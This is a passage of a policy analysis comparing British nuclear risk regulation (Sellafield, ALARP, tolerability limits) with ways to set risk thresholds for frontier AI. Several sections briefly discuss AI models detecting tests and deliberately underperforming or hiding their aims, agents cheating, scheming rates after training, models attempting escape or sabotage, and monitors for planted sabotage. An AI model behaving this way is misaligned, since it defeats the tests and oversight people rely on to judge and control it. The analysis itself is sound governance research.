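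The National Audit Office also found that Sellafield had no effective way to link its annual targets to its long-term dates. The 23 boxes met that year's target for the Magnox silo, even though the pace has to rise more than twentyfold. World Nuclear News's *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up* covers a 2025 report by a committee of MPs, which said Sellafield has missed most of its annual targets for removing waste from several buildings. The NDA replied that regulators accept its current plan as the most effective way to deal with the leak, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear power leakage scandal*.

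ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026), which covers inspections of the two silos up to March, records better operational performance and says staff have learned from the early work. But it describes long-term planning at the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo as "reactive", and ONR is requiring Sellafield to correct weaknesses in its workforce planning. The plan also depends on other old buildings, including the laboratory that tests the waste, which is more than 70 years old and in extremely poor condition. Workers cannot empty the silos without those tests.

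The National Audit Office was already calling the waste at Sellafield an "intolerable risk" in 2012, as RTÉ reported in *British government watchdog says Sellafield waste poses 'intolerable risk'*. ONR has good reason to let the stores remain, but that does not justify every delay. A regulator that allows an intolerable risk for a time needs an end date, yearly targets strict enough to meet it, and a way to make the operator act when it falls behind. Sellafield has had end dates, but its yearly targets have been too weak to meet them.

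### Exceptional reasons

HSE gives an example of the "exceptional reasons" that can keep an activity in the top band: emergency services may run an intolerable risk for a short time to save lives. It also notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war, but it does not list the reasons.

A large benefit cannot by itself justify an intolerable risk, or the top band would rule nothing out. The emergency services are a special case because refusing the risk would leave other people in greater danger. By the same reasoning, a regulator might keep the plant in the example open if it made the only supply of a medicine that kept hundreds of patients alive, but its £20 million profit would not be an exceptional reason.

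ONR can consider whether stopping work on one site would increase the risk on another. But until the government's planned legislation widens ONR's powers, only ministers or Parliament can decide to accept an intolerable risk for the sake of national security or the electricity supply.

Operators sometimes put these reasons into the practicability argument instead. ONR has seen safety cases that use the terms "global ALARP" or "holistic ALARP" to bring in national priorities or limited government budgets. It wants operators to set out such reasons separately. Otherwise an operator could call a risk ALARP on the grounds that the country needs the plant, even though nobody with the authority to make that judgement had done so.

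### When a regulator may move the limit

A regulator could also raise the limit until the plant complies. This is sometimes legitimate, because a limit can be based on a mistake. If scientists established that radiation causes half as many fatal cancers as the linear model predicts, a dose of 40 mSv would carry the risk that regulators now associate with 20 mSv. Regulators could then double the dose limit without accepting any more risk to workers.

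HSE says that public expectations about risk change over time, and that the boundaries between its bands reflect the values of the people concerned and "the practicability of possible solutions". A government could therefore decide openly that a certain benefit justifies more risk than before. It would need to consult the people who would bear that risk, and apply the new limit to every operator in the same position.

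Raising the limit is a surrender if the only reason is that an operator cannot meet it. One test is whether the regulator would have made the same change if every plant could comply. New evidence about radiation would pass this test, since it would be just as relevant if all doses were already below 20 mSv, but the cost of closing a profitable plant would fail it. A regulator that raises limits when compliance is expensive, but does not lower them when a hazard turns out to be worse than expected, is probably also responding to cost.

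HSE considered practicability when it set its limits, so an operator may argue that it should do so again when circumstances change. This argument is reasonable if a whole industry faces a problem nobody anticipated. It is much less convincing when other operators already meet the limit, because they have shown that it is achievable and may have spent a lot to meet it.

A temporary exception is usually better than a higher limit. Letting the plant in the example continue at 1 in 400 would cause an average of 0.03 more deaths a year than making it meet the limit. If the regulator instead raised the limit to 1 in 400 for everyone, and the risk to 2,000 other workers rose from 1 in 1,000 to the new limit, an average of three more of them would die each year. An exception also keeps the failure on record. The government still classes Sellafield's three stores as intolerable, so MPs and auditors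 can treat each missed date as a safety failure. If it had reclassified them as tolerable in 2012, the same missed dates might have looked like ordinary construction delays.

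## Whether a fixed limit can be applied to advanced AI

A fixed limit is hard to enforce if nobody can measure or calculate the risk. Testers can measure what a *frontier AI* model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do, but nobody can reliably calculate how likely it is to cause a disaster.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. For example, a model may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A *capability threshold* is an ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

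Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. It uses this map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would be too high without particular safeguards, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

Suppose the limit is a one in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose also that analysts expect five groups a year to try, and think a model that passes a certain test of laboratory skills would give each group a one in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be five in 1,000, or 50 times the limit, so the company could release the model only with safeguards that stop 98% of attempts. If a later model raised each group's chance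 to one in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8%.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed level of acceptable risk. Under the framework, each level of model capability then requires a minimum level of safeguards, and a developer that cannot provide them must stop development until it can. The paper adds that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so developers mostly have to control those risks by limiting what the model can do.

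The weak point in the example is the estimate of five groups. If 50 groups tried, the same laboratory test and safeguards would allow ten times the intended risk, and the test results would not reveal the mistake. How well a capability threshold limits risk depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate behind it. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

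*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer never stated how much risk it would accept, so readers had to infer it from the developer's capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described thresholds for intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Many developers consider only *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally favour this for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but it requires choosing a baseline. If the baseline includes models already on the market, small increases can add up. Suppose the limit is two extra percentage points, and each of ten releases adds one point to the risk left by the previous release. All ten comply, but the total risk rises by ten points. A company could also include the reckless models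 it expects from competitors, and use them to justify releasing a reckless model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers were still using different baselines.

### The numbers proposed so far

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. He gives a figure for human extinction in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Campos and colleagues give a number to illustrate how a limit could be worded. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, does the same.

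| Harm | Limit | Source | How the source derived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, apparently per year | Russell | Scaled from a figure for nuclear meltdowns of 1 in 10 million a year |
| A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10% a year | Campos and colleagues | Example of the format, with no derivation |
| "Serious harm" from an AI system | 1% acceptable, 5% unacceptable, with no period stated | Caputo and colleagues | Example of how risk tiers could work, with no derivation |

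Only Russell intends his figure as a real limit, and he starts from a meltdown figure that is stricter than actual nuclear rules. US operators must keep the yearly chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 and of a large radioactive release below one in a million, according to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries. Russell then makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown figure, without explaining why that factor is right.

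British limits do not yield a single limit for advanced AI. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying that way equals the yearly chance of extinction. HSE's limit on individual risk to the public would therefore cap that chance at one in 10,000. Extending HSE's line for large accidents to eight billion deaths, which HSE never intended, would instead cap it at about one in 800 billion. Limits also differ among other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

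Published estimates of the danger are far above most of these figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, and Google's Sundar Pichai has said 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20%. It also cites a 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences, 38% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one in ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

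Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Given his limits, this implies a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, equivalent to a 10% risk spread over a century. If the same 10% were spread over ten years, the risk would be about 1% a year, and the systems would be one million to ten million times too dangerous. His conclusion holds in both cases if the risk estimates are even roughly right. But the estimates are personal judgements about AI in general, including systems that nobody has built, and some of them count catastrophes short of extinction.

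A regulator deciding about a single model would need to know that model's share of the total risk limit because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, society bears the risk from all AI companies together. If the total limit were one in 100 million a year and ten companies shared it equally, each would have one in a billion to divide among its models. The period the limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months suits the business year but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

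### What experts want from thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest to other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements were grouped under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and what should happen when a model exceeds one. The table paraphrases the results most relevant to fixed limits.

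| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a "red line", an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.27 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
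| Thresholds should be numerical, at least as ranges | 0.62 |
| A strict rule should decide whether to deploy a model that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts broadly endorsed the British framework, with ALARP in the middle band, but did not agree that crossing the upper limit should automatically block a model. Their average score of zero on that rule could reflect indifference or a split between people with strong views. Without the rule, an upper limit on risk is advisory, like the ONR limits that are only policy.

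Participants were much more willing to stop development over a dangerous capability than over a risk estimate. They agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Private-sector participants were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 against 0.70 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues caution that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

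*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Berkeley, aims to give companies and governments more practical guidance. It covers eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight and discrimination. It defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to things such as public safety, human rights, the economy or social norms. In the British framework, a risk is intolerable when the harm is too likely for its severity. The Berkeley definition leaves out likelihood, though the paper recommends comparing likelihood with severity when setting a threshold.

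They also recommend comparing each model with a suitable baseline, involving many kinds of people in setting thresholds, and leaving a safety margin for errors in the risk estimate. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 and the limit is one in 10,000, the developer should aim for one in a million. This works when the uncertainty is moderate. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million, the target becomes one in ten billion, and the developer would need some way to show that the model meets it.

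### Could testing show compliance?

If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure, which is enough to bring that chance down to 5%. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if the tester allows one failure.

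A company could run 3 million trials of a chatbot to test whether its failure rate is below one in a million. But if the chatbot handles 100 million requests a day, a rate of one in a million still allows 100 failures a day. That may be fine if a failure means a rude answer, but not if a single failure could be a catastrophe. Confirming Russell's looser limit, a one in 100 million chance of extinction per year, would take 300 million years of use without an extinction.

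Safety engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing could not practically confirm failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, because it would take over 300 years even with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers had hoped to combine several separately written programs, each moderately reliable, so that one could cover for another. Butler and Finelli replied that this works only if the programs fail independently, and that confirming their independence would also take an impractical amount of testing.

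In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we have no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50%. Other evidence, such as a careful development process or the record of similar products, helps but cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

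The arithmetic is less favourable for AI models. The trials have to be representative of real use, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. They also have to be independent, and a thousand slightly reworded versions of one prompt are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A new version of the model may behave differently, so earlier trials count for less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform or hide their aims. Even a very large number of trials without a failure would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

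Higher failure rates are much easier to measure. Suppose testers give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) 10,000 chances to cheat, and it cheats 100 times. If the trials are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that its cheating rate under those test conditions is between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

An analyst can't work out the chance of catastrophe from that rate alone, because most cheating harms nobody. They would also need to know how often real tasks offer a similar opportunity, how often the cheating involves something dangerous, and how often people fail to stop it in time. If each of those chances could be anywhere from one in ten to one in 1,000, multiplying them by the cheating rate puts the chance of catastrophe per task somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100 billion. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so many could fail together, which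 makes it misleading to multiply the risk from one copy by the number of copies.

### Intelligent adversaries

Nuclear regulators do not always rely on numbers either. ONR leaves security out of its numerical risk framework because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and plans ahead, so the probability of an attack is much harder to estimate than that of many accidents. Its inspectors instead consider the government's current threat assessment, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, what material is there, and what an attack could do.

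A safeguard's failure rate can be accurate for ordinary users but useless as a measure of protection against skilled attackers. Suppose a safeguard fails on one in a million requests chosen at random. An attacker who sent a million random requests would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker would need far fewer requests, because they would learn something from each refusal about what to try next. They could then publish the method, and the safeguard would fail for everyone who used that method.

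The risk of common crime is easier to estimate, because thousands of criminals acting separately can produce fairly steady statistics, even though each of them plans ahead. Caputo and colleagues think that numerical limits may suit cybersecurity, which already has records of past attacks for comparison and systems for reporting new ones. They also expect AI to enable minor attacks before major ones, which would give analysts some warning. Attempts at biological terrorism are too rare to support similar estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that the evidence is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

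A developer can study a model that acts against it in ways that a security service cannot study a spy. It can run the model thousands of times from the same starting point, inspect its internal workings and control everything it sees, so it can measure how often the model misbehaves in tests. But if the model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may be deceptive. Caputo and colleagues add that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

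A regulator could borrow ONR's approach to security. It would assume that the model will try to escape or sabotage its developer's work, and require controls strong enough to stop it. This requirement could be absolute, with no exception for cost. But it would not be a fixed risk limit, because nobody would know how often the controls might fail against a model more capable than the ones used to test them.

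### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A regulator may be able to apply a fixed limit without a precise risk estimate if the developer has to prove that its model is below the limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year and the evidence shows only that the risk is between one in 1,000 and one in ten million. The developer has not shown that the model meets the limit, so the regulator can refuse it without deciding where in that range the risk lies. If the regulator had to prove that the risk was too high, it would have to allow the model on the same evidence. OSHA had that burden in the *Benzene* case, and its limit was delayed by nine years.

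Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must demonstrate that they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Raman and colleagues want developers to be required to make a positive case for safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this would work in a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The technical team would have to present a safety case to a board before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She accepts that developers cannot yet produce a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025,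 and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer produces a decision, but the number in the limit has almost no effect on it. A developer that cannot show the risk is below one in 10,000 cannot show it is below one in a billion either, and both limits would stop the same models. The decision depends on how much evidence the regulator demands. A regulator that insisted on statistical proof would ban every model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. One that accepted expert judgement would allow some of them, but would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

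Developers would have a strong reason to supply reassuring judgements. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, so that no one assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If each of the five assessors gives half the true probability for their step, the product is 32 times too low. The regulator would need enough expertise to produce its own estimate.

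A more workable version would apply the burden of proof to something that can be tested. A regulator could, for instance, require a developer to show that its monitoring system misses fewer than one in 1,000 sabotage attempts planted by outside experts. About 3,000 trials without a miss would show this, provided the planted attempts resemble real ones. The limit would be fixed and enforceable, and outsiders could verify the result, which the surveyed experts wanted most. Someone would still have to judge how much a limit on missed sabotage reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

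Strict requirements can also push companies to find better methods, as OSHA's vinyl chloride limit did. But the manufacturers could measure vinyl chloride in the air, so they knew when they had met the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a mature science of testing AI models may not be achievable soon, and thinks clear evidence of this should itself trigger a pause. She also expects pressure not to pause, since a project with inconclusive test results may accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary will overtake it.

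## Whether the reasonably practicable test works for advanced AI

To enforce a fixed limit, someone has to show how large the total risk is. The reasonably practicable test requires only an estimate of how much a particular measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Engineers can already estimate both for some machine-learning systems in established industries.

### Checking welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, applies the test to a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A missed defect could make a pressure vessel leak or burst. The paper compares three ways of checking the images: an inspector reads every image, at £350 an image; the model decides alone; or the inspector reads only the images in which the model reports one of the two more serious defects. It assumes that the inspector never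 makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but sets the hardest standard for the model.

The table shows the average cost per image, including repairs and the expected cost of failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Incomplete | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

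The model saves money on sound welds but costs more on defective ones, because it sometimes passes a weld that later fails. If the three defects are equally common, using the model first and then the inspector is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

The model recognised all 60 incomplete welds in its test, but its expected cost on such welds is still high because 60 successes do not prove that it never fails. The calculation includes a roughly one in 64 chance that the model would pass an incomplete weld as sound. Such a failure costs about £97,500 on average, which adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each incomplete weld.

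Further testing would reduce this uncertainty. For 100 images of incomplete welds, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test and lacks British law's bias towards safety. If Locke's factor of three for risks to workers were applied, the operator might have to spend about £15,000 on testing.

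The test works for welds because the harm has a price, engineers can measure the error rate, and they can compare the model with an existing method. Some harms from frontier AI are similar. If a model added one percentage point to the annual chance of a cyberattack that does £1 billion of damage, a filter that halved the added risk would save £5 million a year on average. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to £50 million a year on the filter.

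### When the harm could be extinction

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider how safety engineers would assess frontier AI. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

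ALARP can ease the problem only if the severity of the harm is finite. If it were infinite, ALARP would make the problem worse, because even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe would have infinite value, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every measure with any chance of helping, including never deploying the model.

One way to put a finite value on preventing extinction is to multiply the world's 8.2 billion people by £2 million each, which gives £16.4 quadrillion. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth £16.4 billion, or £164 billion with a disproportion factor of ten. Hardly any safety measure costs that much, so the developer would have to adopt almost every measure that worked, even if it was short of money.

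The total can be challenged as too low or too high. It leaves out people not yet born, although ONR expects nuclear dutyholders to protect future generations as effectively as the present one. It is also about 180 times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it. But a much lower value per life would make little difference. At £200,000 a life, a factor of ten would still justify spending £16.4 billion on the same measure.

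The estimate of how well a measure works matters more. If experts can say only that a measure would cut the chance of extinction by between one in a billion and one in a million, it could be worth anywhere from £16.4 million to £16.4 billion. A developer could defeat almost any proposal by arguing that nobody has shown it would help. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough, as it would under a fixed limit.

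Suppose a developer has adopted every available safeguard and a 5% chance of extinction remains, which amounts to 410 million expected deaths. If nothing else would reduce the risk, the developer has met its duty under ALARP, because the value of the lives at stake is multiplied by a risk reduction of zero. ALARP eases the problem that Feakins and colleagues describe, but only by allowing the developer to go ahead with a risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

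Economic models of AI risk can also lead to society spending less, and accepting more danger, when a risk is harder to reduce. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much society should spend on making it safer. If the chance of extinction starts at 1% and spending could eventually remove half of it, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best policy is to spend 5.9% of GDP and accept a risk of 0.93%. Spending less in the second case is a sensible way to set a budget, since there is no point in paying for measures that don't work, but it leaves society in more danger.

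### Delay as a safety measure

Jones does not consider delay, but a regulator could. ONR wants dutyholders to start with the safest option, which for an AI developer is to wait or not to build the system.

Suppose a year's delay would give researchers time to cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. That reduction would be worth £164 trillion, well over a year of world output, before applying any disproportion factor. ONR would count the developer's lost profit as a cost of the delay. If the delay cost the developer £50 billion, a disproportion factor of ten would oblige it to wait for any reduction in the risk greater than about one in 3 million, and it would have to apply the test again the following year.

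Under the test, a profit of £20 million a year could justify keeping open the plant where 20 workers are at risk, but no company's profit could outweigh a 5% chance of killing everyone. Abandoning the system would remove the whole 5% risk, a benefit valued at £820 trillion, even if waiting no longer made the system safer. The test therefore permits such a risk only if abandoning the project does not count as a safety measure. A developer would argue that it does not, because a duty to carry out an activity safely assumes that the activity will go ahead. *Latimer* suggests that stopping can count, though that case concerned only a slippery floor.

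The calculation so far assumes that nobody else would build the system. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that a rival will launch an equally dangerous system during the year, and that only the first launch matters. Waiting then reduces the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth £16.4 trillion, so the developer would still have to wait.

A more careless rival can reverse the answer. If the rival's system carried a 6% risk of extinction and had a better than even chance of launching first, waiting would make extinction more likely, but only if the developer could stop the rival's launch by launching first. If both systems would launch anyway and their risks are independent, the combined risk is 10.7% if the developer launches now and 9.8% if it waits a year. A developer that relies on this argument should have to show that its own launch would prevent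 the rival's or make it safer.

### The lives that delay could cost

Waiting also harms the public if advanced AI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering risky surgery, who may also die without it. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. The delay would then be justified only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, since a reduction of one point would save 82 million lives on average.

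The factor of ten should not be used in this comparison, because it is meant to favour safety over money, and here lives are at stake on both sides.

Bostrom's own calculation, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching immediately then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If safety research would reduce the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, but it is best to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%.

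These delays are short partly because everyone in the model has the same chance of dying in any year. With 40 years left on average, that chance is 2.5%, more than three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day. Using the actual rate in the same formula would lengthen the eight-month delay to roughly a decade, though launching at once would still be optimal under the model if the initial risk were 5%.

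Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower threshold. They assume AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop it only if the one-off chance of extinction is below 0.28%. Much of the gap between 0.28% and 97% depends on what AI is expected to provide. Extra income matters less to people as they get richer, whereas Bostrom's basic model values every extra year of life equally. Jones likewise reports that in his earlier work, relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. A developer required to weigh these benefits could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing how optimistic to be about medicine.

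Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply a particular policy, and he leaves out the interests of future generations. But Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. An average is also a poor guide to what people should have to tolerate. At the 97% figure, almost everyone would expect to be killed, and the average rises only because survivors in the remaining 3% of cases would live so long. A limit of tolerability would rule out that gamble whatever the average.

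*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, offers another reason not to weigh costs against benefits in this way. It distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to achieve a goal already set. It says the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known advocate of cost-benefit analysis, recommends only cost-effectiveness analysis where there is a risk of catastrophic damage. Cost-effectiveness analysis fits a fixed limit better than ALARP, because the regulator would set the limit first and developers would then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

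### Making the test work in practice

In other industries, as Feakins and colleagues explain, engineers can derive safety requirements from industry standards and regulations, but frontier AI has few established ones yet. Many common safeguards are also unreliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that a public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, and that users can often recover dangerous abilities that developers have tried to make a model "unlearn". Adopting the usual safeguards would therefore not show that the risk is ALARP.

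An AI regulator could treat the best-established safeguards as a minimum and ask each developer to justify stopping there, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does with novel plants. This would prevent a developer from using the lack of standards as an excuse to do nothing, though it would not make the safeguards more reliable.

A harder problem is that developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used a training method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the rest as residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that some developers treat crossing a capability threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason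 to add safeguards. Outside assessors are not always independent, because the developer may choose and pay them, define what they examine and block publication of their findings.

Like AI developers, British dutyholders judge their own risks first, but they have to defend that judgement to an inspector and, if necessary, in court. An AI regulator would need similar powers, along with enough access to test developers' claims and the authority to stop a launch. It could also assign assessors in rotation and pay them from a common fund. Without such a regulator, the developer would have the final say on which precautions were "reasonably practicable".

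AI methods can change within months, which is a problem for any detailed rule. The practicability test works fairly well here because the duty is continuous. If one company finds a cheap way to detect scheming, others may have to adopt it without any change in the law. Companies would also have to reassess a model after retraining it, as Di Francesco and colleagues recommend for models in engineering. Guidance on how to meet the duty is more likely to go out of date. ONR published its current ALARP guide in October 2025 and does not plan to review it until January 2029. An AI regulator would probably have to update its guidance on good practice several times a year, and inspectors would need to know about new methods before the guidance covered them.

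The rule that only the dutyholder's own undertaking counts is a bigger problem. Suppose ten developers each take every practicable precaution and each still leaves an independent 0.5% chance of extinction. The combined risk is nearly 5%. A joint pause might reduce that risk more than anything one developer could do alone, but under this rule no developer has a duty to arrange one.

The same rule can make the test stricter. A developer may count its own lost profit as a cost of delay, but not the medical treatments that the public would have to wait for. Read literally, the test would require the developer to delay its system for a tiny reduction in the risk, even if millions of people died because of the delay. A sensible regulator would want to consider those deaths, but the developer should not be the one to estimate how many there would be.

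Legislators could solve part of this problem by writing a different duty for AI. They could make the regulator responsible for the combined risk and let it impose the same condition on every developer at once. That would also stop domestic developers from using each other as a reason to hurry, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

### What the test adds to a fixed limit

Most considerations for choosing between the two requirements favour a limit for the gravest AI risks. Extinction is irreversible, and most of the people who would die have not agreed to the risk. The lack of good practice makes the practicability test less reliable, though a limit is hard to apply because the risk is hard to measure. Some uses have substitutes, since a hospital that wants software to read scans does not need a superintelligence. But nobody knows of a substitute for a cure for ageing, and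 a limit that appeared to withhold one might be as hard to sustain as the saccharin ban. A strict limit could encourage developers to invent better safeguards, or it could stop development altogether if they found none that worked.

The test mainly adds pressure to keep reducing risk below the limit. Suppose the limit on the chance of extinction were one in 10,000 and a developer could somehow show that its system was at one in 20,000. The limit alone would let the developer stop there. But a measure that halved the remaining risk would be worth £410 billion, so the practicability test would almost certainly require the developer to adopt it.

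The test can also help when nobody can estimate the total risk. If one monitoring system catches twice as many planted sabotage attempts as another at the same cost, a developer should use the better one whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or one in a million. If the developer's record of options omits delay, an inspector could ask why.

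## What AI laws and company commitments require now

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations promised not to build or release an AI model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. *New voluntary commitments* reproduces the wording, under which each company also judges whether the risk left after safeguards would stay below its thresholds.

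This was a fixed limit in form, with no exception for cost or for a rival that went ahead. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models were below them, and nobody could force it to keep its promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, which could cover AI help with building biological and chemical weapons. Two and a half years later, developers still mainly use their own thresholds.

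### What the laws add

The EU's AI Act comes closest to turning the Seoul promise into a legal duty. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

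Under the Code, a developer must decide in advance how to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and it must leave a safety margin. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risks.

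A developer that signs the Code must therefore stop if its safeguards fall short of a standard it wrote itself. If that standard is too lax, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

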